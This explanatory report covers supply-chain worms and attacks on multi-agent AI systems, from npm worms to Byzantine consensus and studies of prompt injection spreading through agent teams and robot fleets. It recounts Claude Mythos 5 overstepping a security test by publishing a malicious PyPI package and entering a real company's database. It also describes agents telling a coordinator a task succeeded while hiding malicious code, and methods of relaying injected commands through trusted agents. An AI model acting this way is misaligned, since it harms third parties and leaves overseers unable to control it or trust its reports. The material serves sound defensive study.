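The attacker published the malware without stealing an npm token, according to TanStack's own account in traeai's *Postmortem*. Anyone may propose a change to an open-source project, and TanStack's build system processed these proposals automatically. The attacker used one to plant files in a store that the project's release process later reused. When that process ran, the planted code took a short-lived publishing credential from the build machine's memory. The malware therefore went out under TanStack's genuine publishing identity, and the attacker never altered the publishing instructions, according to Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321*.

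GitHub had recommended such short-lived credentials after the first wave. They remove the long-lived tokens that a worm can collect from developers' laptops, but they don't help when the attacker's code is already running on the machine that receives them. Mini Shai-Hulud could also forge provenance records, which are signed statements of how a build system made a package and from what source. *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust*, from the software company Runtime Verification, argues that people wrongly treat proof of the publisher as proof that a package does what it claims.

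An outside researcher spotted the TanStack attack within 20 to 26 minutes, according to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*. The maintainers marked the bad versions as deprecated within the hour, which warns people who install them, and npm removed the files that evening. By then the malware had reached other companies. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed its users' data or altered its software, according to its *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). But Apostol's *OpenAI Addresses TanStack NPM Supply-Chain Attack Impact* reports that the attack affected two employees' devices. Because of a fault in another organization's build system, OpenAI decided to replace the certificates that identify its Mac applications as genuine, and its Mac users had to update by 12 June. The monitoring company Grafana Labs faced a ransom incident. Its *Post-incident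 review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the breach was limited to the company's GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems.

By mid-May, Trent reports, Mini Shai-Hulud had poisoned more than 170 npm packages and a few on PyPI, Python's main package registry. His blog also covers two later attacks. The first, ChainDrop, began on 4 August with the account of a maintainer behind the widely used keyv and cacheable packages. It produced more than 2,200 malicious versions of over 400 packages within about four hours, and later counts exceeded 1,300 packages. On 8 October, a related worm appeared in one version of a package from Tensorlake, which provides sandboxes for AI agents (isolated environments that stop programs from making lasting changes outside them). Researchers flagged that version within minutes, npm removed it, and a clean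 one followed.

GitHub, which operates the registry, scans every version of every npm package for malware and finds malicious code in hundreds of new packages a day, but a person confirms each finding before the company acts. If the scanner wrongly flagged even 1% of 30,000 packages a day, automatic removal would block 300 legitimate ones.

The victims may not notice much either. Antipov (2026), in *Атака, которая выглядит как обычная работа ИИ-агента*, reports CrowdStrike's finding that one npm worm's commands and requests closely resembled those of legitimate coding assistants. Some of the worm's functions also started only after hours or days, which made it harder to trace the damage to the package that caused it.

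During 2026, GitHub changed several defaults to stop corrupted packages from spreading. Version 12 of npm runs installation scripts only if the user approves them. Maintainers can also choose staged publishing, which holds a release until a person approves it with a second form of identification, so a token stolen from a build system is not enough to publish it. GitHub announced both changes before ChainDrop, which still spread through installation scripts and stolen tokens. The new defaults protect only people who have adopted them, and staged publishing is optional.

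Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates to a project's packages, now waits until a new version is three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes. The delay helps because security companies examine new packages immediately. Three days would have been more than enough to catch the malicious TanStack and Tensorlake versions, but not the SolarWinds backdoor, which went undetected for months.

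### The malicious package from Claude Mythos 5

People built and released all these worms. In 2026 an AI model uploaded a malicious package to a real registry during a security test, although nobody had told it to attack anything outside the test.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected.

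The model found a document instructing the fictional company's new developers to install a Python package from PyPI, but no package of that name existed. The model registered the name and uploaded malicious code so that the company's machines would install it. Registration took most of the run. The model reached the internet at about its 30th action and published the package at about its 1,400th. In between, it searched for a phone number to open an email account, tried to get money to pay for one, and found a free email provider that PyPI accepted.

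The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems automatically removed it. In that time, 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that routinely install new packages in sandboxes to look for malware. One company's scanner exposed its own credentials to the package it was examining. The model had no prior information about the company, but it used those credentials to enter the company's live database.

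This attack did not require a stolen key or a trusted publisher. PyPI lets people claim unused package names, so the attacker could start with one that appeared in a company's instructions. The scanner was vulnerable because its job was to install packages from strangers. A sandbox gives limited protection if the code inside it can obtain credentials that work outside it.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment, because the model had apparently believed that everything it found was part of the exercise. But after a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded in September that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. The investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the responses that the model had received from other systems during the run, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of these responses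 to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly recognised such a sign in about 1% of its actions during the run.

Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to write that it might be real, but did not significantly change its actions. A plain statement that the host was on the public internet always stopped the original upload plan, although in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead. A reminder to stay within the named systems stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. This suggests that giving a maintenance agent its safety rules once, at the start of a long job, may not be enough, but Anthropic tested the reminder only near points where the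 model had taken harmful actions.

Both explanations have some merit. Anthropic believes that the incident would not have happened if the test had been properly isolated, and that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack anything. But the model took more than a thousand actions to get a malicious package onto a public registry, which the open connection allowed but did not require. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved in these ways about 30% of the time, which is a clear improvement but still high for an agent with power over many machines. Anthropic made these assessments of its own models, and it has given the independent evaluator METR wide access for a separate investigation.

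### Registries that connect strangers

The 15 systems received the model's package because they used the same public registry, although none was connected to the fictional company the model was trying to reach. Registries of tools for AI agents and marketplaces for skill packages can connect organisations in the same way.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, offer a way to think about who can respond. They wrote this framework at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government and published it in August. It sorts systems by the minimum amount of common governance that the agents in them share:

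- Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can change any part of the system.
- Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment, such as a platform or marketplace, and agree on its rules.
- In open environments, agents work through public infrastructure that no central authority governs.

The less governance the agents share, the more an organisation depends on others to prevent or repair a failure. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to work out where their own control ends.

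The warehouse may not be under singular governance, even though one company owns the robots, the maintenance agent and the repository. If the maintenance agent reads suppliers' fault reports with a skill package from a public marketplace, and installs new versions automatically, the package's author can change the instructions of an agent that can change 200 robots. If 50 warehouses of the same size use that package, an attacker who steals the author's publishing account could reach 10,000 robots. The 50 companies may be competitors and may never have heard of the author.

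A skill package can be harmful even if it contains no malicious code, because the agent follows the package's written instructions. The AgentWorm experiments, described later, tested this kind of package as a carrier. Ordinary package worms have begun to target agents too. Tenable found that Mini Shai-Hulud altered the setup of AI coding agents so that the worm could persist on a developer's machine. The poisoned Tensorlake package was a tool for people who build agents.

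The organisations that share the defence of such a network cannot give one another orders. A public registry such as npm falls somewhere between the framework's federated and open types. GitHub can withdraw a package from everyone at once, but it doesn't control its users' machines or all the systems on which publishers build their packages. Each warehouse company can refuse automatic updates to the skill package, but only the package's author can repair the system that builds it.

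The author also has to remove the worm before cancelling the stolen tokens. Trent reports that some recent worms detect when the tokens are cancelled and, if still on the machine, can erase the victim's files. Even after the registry has removed a package, copies remain wherever people installed or saved it. CISA therefore told organisations in 2025 to search their stores of downloaded packages for the affected versions, since a company's build system could otherwise keep installing a poisoned version that npm had already deleted.

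## How false data from one agent misleads the others

A false status message can send a warehouse robot the wrong way even when its own software is sound. The size of the error depends on how the robot combines the false report with the honest ones.

Robots combine reports because single sensors are unreliable. If five robots measure the same temperature with small random errors, the average is usually more accurate than a typical single reading. They can find a common value without a central computer. Each robot repeatedly exchanges values with its neighbours and adopts the average of its own value and theirs, until all of them hold nearly the same number. Engineers call this consensus, and it works well as long as every robot follows the rule.

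### One liar in an average

Suppose four honest robots start with an estimate of 20 degrees, and an attacker makes a fifth robot report 100 degrees in every round. Each round, the honest robots replace their estimates with the average of all five values. Their estimate is (4 × 20 + 100) / 5 = 36 degrees after one round and (4 × 36 + 100) / 5 = 48.8 degrees after two.

The honest robots start 80 degrees below the false value, and the gap shrinks by a fifth in each round. After t rounds their estimate is therefore

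100 − 80 × 0.8^t

This gives about 91 degrees by round ten and 99 by round 20. The compromised robot supplies only one value in five, but the others converge on its value because it is the only one that never changes. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) point out in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* that one member can bring a whole averaging network to any value it chooses by holding its own value constant. Adding honest robots only delays this. With 99 honest robots and one compromised one, the gap to the false value still halves every 69 rounds.

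Honest robots can resist by continuing to give weight to their first readings. If each gives half the weight to its original 20 degrees and half to the new average, the estimates settle at 33.3 instead of 100. However, honest robots that started with different readings would then never fully agree. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, found that a rule of this type, taken from research on human opinions, closely matches how groups of language-model agents change their opinions. One stubborn and persuasive agent could take over the group. Making the others more stubborn protected them but made agreement harder, and adding honest agents required more computing. Abedini and colleagues therefore prefer to lower the weight of suspect agents during the discussion.

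### Discarding extreme values

LeBlanc and colleagues instead have each robot ignore the most extreme values it receives. Their filter is called W-MSR, short for Weighted Mean-Subsequence-Reduced. The operator first chooses a number F, the most bad robots that the system should tolerate. In every round, each honest robot then does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
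2. Among the values above its own, it discards the F largest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the smallest values below its own.
3. It averages what remains with its own value.

With F set to 1, each robot at 20 degrees discards only the 100. The remaining values average 20, so the attack fails.

The lying robot can still shift the result slightly when the honest readings differ. Suppose they are 19, 20, 21 and 22 degrees. If the fifth robot reports 100, the honest robots settle at 21, and if it reports 0, they settle at 20. They never use the false value, but rejecting it uses up their one discard at that end of the list, while most of them also discard an honest reading at the other end. The damage is small because honest estimates can't leave the range in which they started. LeBlanc and colleagues prove this for any network in which no honest robot has more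 than F bad neighbours.

The guarantee fails if F is too low. If two of the five robots report 100 and F is still 1, each honest robot discards one false value and averages the other with three honest ones. The estimate then reaches 95.5 degrees by round ten.

Setting F high can also keep robots from agreeing, because they discard too many values. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight robots in two groups of four. Each robot has links to everyone in its own group and to two robots in the other, so an attacker would have to remove five robots to split the network. But if the groups start with different values and F is 2, every robot discards both values from the other group, and the groups never agree even though no robot sends false data.

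LeBlanc and colleagues therefore state a condition that they call network robustness. For any two groups of robots with no member in common, every robot in one of the groups, or at least F + 1 robots across the two, must have at least F + 1 neighbours outside their own group. If a robot has F + 1 outside neighbours whose values are all above or all below its own, it can't discard all of those values, so some outside information gets through. The network needs F + 1 such robots because F of them may be bad.

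Five robots that all receive data from one another meet the condition for F = 2. An operator can build a larger network by starting with those five and adding robots one at a time, each receiving data from at least five that are already there. The warehouse robots have about that many links each, so in principle a network of 200 could tolerate two robots sending false data. In practice, each robot receives data from whichever robots are nearby, so the network doesn't follow this pattern, and LeBlanc and colleagues knew of no efficient way to check whether an arbitrary network meets the condition.

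Two is also a low limit if the attacker controls the maintenance agent, because one corrupted update could make all 200 robots send false data. The update could also remove the filter, which is software too.

### Telling each neighbour a different lie

The limit of two liars among five robots assumes that a liar sends everyone the same value, as in a radio broadcast. Over separate connections, it could tell one neighbour that an aisle is clear and another that it is blocked. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows how many honest members a group needs to withstand this.

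"The Byzantine Generals Problem" describes a commander who sends an order, either "attack" or "retreat", to several lieutenants. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent. The lieutenants can compare what they heard, but their messages are unsigned, so a traitor can misreport the order.

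One traitor in a group of three can keep the two loyal members from agreeing. Suppose a commander sends orders to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they heard. The first lieutenant hears "attack", but the second says he heard "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying about a loyal commander's order, or the commander is a traitor who sent two different orders. The first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases, so he must attack in both, because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who heard "retreat" must retreat. So when the commander is the traitor, the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

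With four generals, a majority vote solves the problem. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, and each tells the other two what he received. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true copies of the order and one false copy. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. They retreat if no order has a majority.

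A group of n members using unsigned messages can withstand f traitors only if n ≥ 3f + 1. Withstanding two traitors requires at least seven members, and a group of 200 robots could withstand at most 66. Lamport and colleagues prove the limit by reducing larger groups to the case of three. If some method let 3f generals withstand f traitors, three generals could use it by each playing the parts of f generals. A single traitor would then control only f parts, so the three generals could withstand one traitor, which is impossible.

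Signatures remove this limit. If nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed order unnoticed, a lieutenant cannot invent an order from a loyal commander. If a commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants can catch him by comparing them. Three generals can then withstand one traitor, and larger groups can withstand any number, as long as the loyal members can reach one another.

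But signatures do little against a compromised maintenance agent that sends every robot the same false data. If it signs one false map and sends it to all 200 robots, they compare copies, find no contradiction and use the map. The robots have still met both of the generals' requirements, which are about agreement. Lamport and colleagues recognised that their methods ensure every processor uses the same input, but that if the input may be wrong, the system needs several separate devices to supply it.

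### Small lies and shared sensors

Discarding extreme values filters out a robot's report of 100 degrees in a 20-degree room, but a patient attacker would choose a more believable value. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated 14 nodes, one of them malicious, with honest starting values between 0 and 1. Plain averaging let the malicious node pull the others outside that range. W-MSR, which discards extreme values, kept them inside it, but the malicious node could still choose their final value by starting at that value and staying there.

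The harm a plausible false value can do depends on how far apart the honest values are. A one-degree error in a room's temperature is usually harmless. But if honest robots' estimates of the safe braking distance range from one to three metres, a compromised robot could cause a collision by pulling the group's estimate towards one metre, without reporting anything implausible.

The filter can discard correct values when several robots share a sensor. Suppose that four robots get the room temperature from one ceiling sensor, while a fifth has its own thermometer. An attacker makes the ceiling sensor read 100 degrees when the room is at 20. With F set to 1, the four robots discard the only correct value as an outlier. The fifth discards one of the four false values and averages the other three with its own, which gives 80 degrees. Because one faulty sensor can produce four false reports, F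 has to count every robot that a single fault can corrupt, whether the fault comes from a shared sensor, a shared map, a common supplier or an update from the same maintenance agent.

### Voters that fail together

Software agents often vote on an answer instead of averaging numbers, and voting has a similar limit. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) found that majority voting in simulated trading teams protected the decision only while the compromised analysts were in the minority. But an attacker may not need to compromise a majority if several honest voters believe one false report.

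Agents that run on the same language model often make the same choice, as Anthropic's experiments with branch names showed, and even different models share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The number of effectively independent votes among k voters is k / (1 + (k − 1) × c), where c is the average correlation between their errors. Nine voters with a correlation of 0.391 give 2.18 effective votes, and adding more voters of the same sort could never raise that number above about 2.6.

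When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. Some of the questions were ambiguous, and Kohli counted the answer that most of 100 people gave as correct, so not every "error" was a plain mistake. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found a similar pattern in mathematics, where the answers are definite. All 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. Voting could not have solved those problems, because no model gave the right answer.

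Choosing better models doesn't remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or base architecture. These studies measured ordinary mistakes, so they don't measure how likely a deliberate lie is to fool a whole panel. But they suggest that an operator should not count nine agreeing agents as nine separate confirmations, especially if all nine read the same false report.

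### When the voters are language models

The mathematical guarantees also assume that honest members follow the rule exactly, which language models may fail to do. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4 to 16 agents, which had no preferred number, to agree on a number between 0 and 50. Even with no bad agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement within 50 rounds. Bad agents mostly stopped the group from agreeing and rarely led it to a false value, which for robots waiting at a crossing would mean a traffic jam more often than a crash.

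Warning the agents that some of them might be malicious also reduced valid agreement by the larger of the two models from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though every agent was honest.

Ordinary code around the model can help honest agents agree. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, gave 15 honest agents a similar task and added two bad ones. At the study's standard settings, the honest agents agreed in one of ten trials. When a program first discarded the extreme proposals, they agreed in all ten. The filter also worked when it was set to handle six bad agents but fewer were present, which is useful because an operator rarely knows the true number. However, the bad agents proposed values towards the ends of the scale and did not know about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an agent proposing values inside the honest range could get past it. Both studies used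 small models, so stronger ones may agree more often.

Written answers have no largest or smallest value to discard. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which each agent scores its neighbours' answers and drops up to F that it rates below its own. The paper compares this with a method that relies on each sender's stated confidence, using seven agents, one of which was hostile and always claimed to be completely certain. On 30 common-sense questions, in a network where every agent heard every other, the strongest agents' accuracy fell from 85% to 17% with the stated-confidence method and from 83% to 82% with the receivers' own scores. This is a large difference, although the sample is small. The scoring method still depends on the receiver recognising a bad answer, which is hard when the question is about an aisle it can't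 see.

### A liar among four scouts

Anthropic tested this harder situation in its 2026 experiments. A listening agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not observe. It relied on four scripted programs, called scouts, that each reported on part of the world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decisions. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict an honest one. Nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

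Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, even when they contradict each other. "Learn who lies" ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. The second policy requires only a record of who disagreed with whom, with no information about motives.

Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, even as the scout lied more often. The Sonnet models' accuracy fell as low as 62%, which is not much better than guessing between two routes. Newer models generally came closer to the better policy, and the models ranked in the same order in four scenarios. However, the scout followed a script and did not adapt to the listener. A real attacker could be honest until the listener trusted it, then lie once when it mattered most.

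Agents that are more suspicious of each other don't always make better decisions, as another of Anthropic's experiments showed. Groups of four agents chose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew facts that the others didn't, and together these favoured the right one. Psychologists call this a hidden-profile task. The group succeeds only if an agent speaks up against the apparent consensus and the others believe it.

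Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups of the other models were right only 17% to 36% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance, because the shared facts favored the wrong choice. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups had the information they needed but failed to use it.

These errors need opposite corrections. An agent that distrusts everyone who disagrees with the group will resist a single agent sending false data, but it will also ignore one that correctly reports something the others missed. In the warehouse, only one robot may have seen an oil spill, and a filter like W-MSR would discard its report along with the false ones. It makes sense to filter repeated measurements of the same thing, such as temperature, but to check rare warnings individually. Another robot can go and look for the spill, and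 if the warning is false, the fleet loses only a little time.

### A bias with no false statement

Discarding outliers and comparing reports both require a checkable claim. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studied an influence that contains no such claim. Language models associate some unrelated pieces of text with each other. For example, a model instructed to love a particular three-digit number may become more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal.

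Weckbecker and colleagues put six copies of a small model in a chain and gave only the first one such an instruction. That agent passed on its enthusiasm for the number to the second, which wrote to the third, and so on. The researchers then asked every agent for its favourite animal. They excluded the few conversations, under 1%, in which an agent had mentioned the animal.

The bias reached every agent in the chain but weakened along the way. On average, numbers associated with lions made the first agent name the lion 427 times as often as before, and the sixth 3.1 times as often. Part of this increase came from talking about numbers at all, since random numbers also raised the rate. Compared with random numbers, the increase was about 20-fold in the first agent, 6-fold in the second and 2-fold in the sixth. Only three of the ten animals tested still showed a statistically significant effect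 at the end of the chain.

The compromised robot in the averaging example had a much stronger effect because it repeated its value in every round. Here the message went down the chain once, and each agent rewrote it. Results were about the same when the messages also travelled back. Weckbecker and colleagues suspect the bias would be stronger if the first agent kept repeating it, but they did not test this.

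A preference for lions is harmless, so the researchers also looked for numbers that made a model more or less truthful. In a chain of three agents, they compared the most helpful number with the most harmful one on questions about common misconceptions. Accuracy differed by 1.8 percentage points for the first agent and 1.3 for the third. Openly telling a model to behave badly had a much larger effect, cutting its accuracy from 78.7% to 63.4%.

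The attack also required access to the first agent's standing instructions, and the associations differ between models, so a group of agents running different models might not pass the bias on. An attacker who could rewrite a maintenance agent's instructions would have quicker ways to do damage. This attack's advantage is that a person or program reading the messages would find no false readings or suspicious orders, only an agent that seems to favor a particular number unusually strongly.

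## How harmful commands pass through trusted agents

The maintenance agent has permission to change the warehouse robots' settings, so an attacker without that permission can make the robots brake late by giving the agent a reason to change them. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority induces an authorized program to act for them.

### The compiler and the billing file

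Norm Hardy described the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers ran Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also had permission to write to the billing file, where it recorded each customer's computing time. *Confused Deputy*, a set of university lecture slides, explains that an attack begins when a customer names the billing file as the place for the debugging notes. The operating system confirms that the compiler may write to that file and lets it overwrite the bills.

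The customer had no right to access the billing file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. It couldn't distinguish writes the compiler made for the company from writes it made for the customer.

The same thing can happen in the warehouse, where ordinary robots may send status messages but may not change settings. Suppose an attacker controls robot 17. If robot 17 orders the maintenance agent to make the whole fleet brake at one metre, the agent refuses. So robot 17 instead reports that it has completed a brake test and that one metre is now the approved distance. The agent is supposed to act on status reports, so it puts the new setting into an update and signs it. All 200 robots accept the update after confirming that the maintenance agent may change their settings.

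Language models are especially easy to confuse in this way because they lack the separate channels for commands and data that programmers use to prevent SQL injection. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore suggests, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". According to The Record, the agency thinks there is a good chance prompt injection will never be completely fixed.

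### Requests refused from a user but accepted from an agent

Early research on prompt injection mostly studied attacks on single agents. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested whether one poisoned document could also control agents that never opened it. They built chains of agents running GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first agent read an email, PDF or web page containing hidden instructions, and the later ones worked on its output. The instructions told each agent to abandon its task, do something for the attacker and pass the instructions on.

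The attack needed at least three agents to steal data. One read the document, another fetched personal records from a file, and a third wrote code to send the records to the attacker. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, instructions that did not copy themselves rarely controlled more than two agents. Self-copying instructions spread to more agents, and are covered in more detail in the next section, with the AgentWorm and Mind Viruses experiments.

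Lee and Tiwari also released a self-copying instruction in simulated towns whose residents met in random pairs. It reached all ten residents of one town by turn 4.7 on average, and all 20 of another by turn 6.3. It died out after about three turns unless it also made the residents' memory system rate it as very important.

GPT-4o, the stronger model, was better than GPT-3.5 Turbo at ignoring the hidden instructions, but it made fewer mistakes when it followed them, so the attack succeeded more often on GPT-4o overall.

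One defence put the sending agent's name in front of each message so that the receiver would not mistake it for a request from the user. This alone cut the attack's success by only 5%, but combined with a standing instruction never to alter the user's request, it reduced the success rate to 3%. The attacks were handwritten, and Lee and Tiwari warn that automatically generated ones might get past such defences.

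In March 2025, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov showed in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* that a false error message could be enough to make a team of agents run a harmful program. They tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three software kits for building such teams. A user asked the team to read a file or web page, which led to a harmful program and an error message stating that the team had to run the program to see the contents. The agent that read it passed the message on as an ordinary error, the coordinating agent looked for a way around the error, and the code-running agent ran the program.

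When the researchers directly asked GPT-4o to run harmful code, it never did. When the request came as an error report from a web page, teams of agents using GPT-4o ran the code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on how the team was organised. Standard prompt injections almost always failed against the same agent toolkits. The contrast was smaller for Google's Gemini 1.5 models, which complied with about 40% of direct requests.

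One agent's refusal did not always stop the rest of its team. In one trial the coding agent refused to produce harmful code, so the file-reading agent wrote some and added a comment that nobody should run it, but the code-running agent ran it. In several other trials the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings next to it, but told the coordinator only that its task had succeeded. The coordinator then ordered it to run the program.

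### Reaching an agent that outsiders can't contact

An operator might try to protect a maintenance agent by letting it take requests only from other agents. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (December 2025), Liang, Yin and colleagues attacked a system that protected its most powerful agent this way. That agent could change files and run system commands. The attacker could put text or images where an exposed agent would read them, and could ask the system questions as an ordinary user.

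The researchers first used such questions to work out which agents existed and which passed work to which. They then wrote a message that would look like a normal subtask to each agent on the way to the powerful one. They ran 9,000 trials with three software kits and the models GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Depending on the set-up, the powerful agent carried out the attacker's instruction in 40% to 78% of trials. Harmless but irrelevant commands generally got through more often than destructive ones. When the researchers skipped the first step and sent a destructive instruction in every direction, it usually succeeded less than 10% of the time.

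Liang and colleagues also attacked local copies of two popular applications, one for research and one for financial trading, and succeeded in 17 of 20 scenarios. Two attacks failed because the poisoned text ended up in a saved report that no agent read again. The third failed because the channel carried almost nothing but numbers. This suggests a simple precaution. If a maintenance agent needs only a robot's battery level, the robot should be able to send it only a number. The number could still be false, as in the temperature example, but it couldn't contain an instruction.

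Newer models refuse more direct requests, but harmful commands can still reach them through other agents. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated robot teams in which the attacker could speak to only one robot, in *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*. GPT-5.1, the newest model in the study, scored 100 out of 100 for resisting direct requests to break the rules. Unsafe behaviour still spread among the warehouse robots it controlled, with a score of 0.62 on a scale from 0 (no other robot affected) to 1. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.69 on the same scale.

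Of 832 unsafe events in the study, 320 came directly from the robot that the attacker spoke to, and 512 (61.5%) followed messages that other robots had forwarded. A test that only checks whether one robot refuses a stranger would miss most of these events.

### Five tasks for simulated robot teams

The same group published a larger study in August 2026. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Coordination Becomes a Threat*, compared three ways of organising a team:

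- In a peer-to-peer team, each robot has its own language model, and the robots agree on what to do by messaging one another.
- In a plan-first team, a central planner writes an initial plan, and the robots then work out the details among themselves.
- In a planner-led team, the robots send feedback to a central planner, which revises the plan and assigns the work. They don't message one another.

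The peer-to-peer teams had three tasks: patrolling a warehouse without leaving assigned zones, working in a hospital without filming private areas, and escorting hazardous cargo. The other two kinds of team patrolled a warehouse with six ground robots and three drones, and matched items to suitable carriers before handing them over. All the reported results come from simulation. Huang and colleagues describe a connection to physical Unitree robots but leave validation on real teams, with their sensor noise, network delays and human interruptions, to future work.

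The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B. These are far from the newest models, but Unitree staff told them that one robot dog then on sale in China used Qwen3. The researchers ran every combination five times with safety rules in the robots' instructions and five times without.

They also tested two attacker positions. An outsider could only talk to one robot and tried to make it repeat an unsupported claim to its team as a progress report, a risk notice or a handover. An insider controlled one robot and could send such messages in its name. Neither could alter the models or take over the planner.

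To measure the damage, the researchers listed the violations that each task made possible, such as a particular robot leaving its zone, and called each one an unsafe action slot. The study's three headline figures are hard to interpret without their definitions and settings:

| Figure | What it measures | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| 96.7% entry endorsement | Share of cases in which the first robot passed on the outsider's claim and at least one other robot accepted, repeated or acted on it | Peer-to-peer teams, all three models and three tasks, no safety rules |
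| 97.8% unsafe-action success | Total violation score divided by the number of slots (44 out of 45), with more weight for severe violations and for claims that had passed through several robots | Plan-first patrol with drones, GPT-3.5 Turbo or Qwen3, with safety rules |
| 88.3% of unsafe action slots | Share of possible violations that occurred (53 out of 60) | Planner-led item matching, GPT-3.5 Turbo, no safety rules |

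These figures can't fairly be ranked against each other or used to rank the three kinds of team. Entry endorsement measures whether a claim spreads, and a claim can spread without causing harm. Even with safety rules, the peer-to-peer teams had an endorsement rate of 92.9%, yet GPT-4o's robots committed only 8 of 30 possible violations in the warehouse patrol. The 88.3% is the worst result for its task and kind of team. When the researchers restored the safety rules, GPT-3.5 Turbo's violations fell from 53 to 23 out of 60, and GPT-4o had one.

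Only the plan-first and planner-led teams had the same tasks, so they allow a fairer comparison. In the patrol with drones, when the robots had safety rules and the attacker was an outsider, the plan-first teams committed 44, 31 and 44 of 45 possible violations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen3, respectively. The planner-led teams committed 7, 9 and 3. Keeping the planner involved throughout therefore greatly reduced violations, but it protected less against an insider when the robots had no safety rules. In that case, the planner-led teams committed 30 of 40 possible violations with every model.

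Insiders generally did more damage than outsiders, and did it sooner. With safety rules in place, the number of violations peaked after an average of about 22 rounds of messages for insiders and 39 for outsiders. But in the plan-first patrol with GPT-4o, the outsider caused 31 of 45 possible violations and the insider caused none of 40. The researchers counted the first robot's violations only for the outsider, which accounts for at most five of the 31. An attacker with less access may sometimes do more damage by getting an honest robot to make the claim.

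The safety rules improved the robots' individual judgement, raising their average score for resisting unsafe requests from 65.5 to 91.4 out of 100. Yet the peer-to-peer robots using Qwen3 committed 28 of 30 possible violations in the warehouse patrol. A rule against leaving the assigned zone is of limited help if a robot believes a teammate's report that the zone has changed.

### Checking the claim as well as the sender

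Huang and colleagues' defence, the Claim Provenance and Verification Gate, checks each message before the next robot or the planner uses it. The gate looks for supporting evidence, such as a local inspection or a verified record from the planner. If it finds some, it passes the message on unchanged. Otherwise, it adds a warning that the claim doesn't prove that an area is clear, a job is complete or somebody has given approval. The version they tested did not block any messages.

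They tested it only with Qwen3, on one task for each kind of team, with the safety rules in place. The table gives the share of attack attempts that led to any violation.

| Team and task | Attacker | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-to-peer, warehouse patrol | Outsider | 93.3% | 44.4% |
| Peer-to-peer, warehouse patrol | Insider | 100.0% | 55.6% |
| Plan-first, patrol with drones | Outsider | 87.5% | 37.5% |
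| Plan-first, patrol with drones | Insider | 66.7% | 54.2% |
| Planner-led, item matching | Outsider | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| Planner-led, item matching | Insider | 38.9% | 16.7% |
| Average | | 70.0% | 36.6% |

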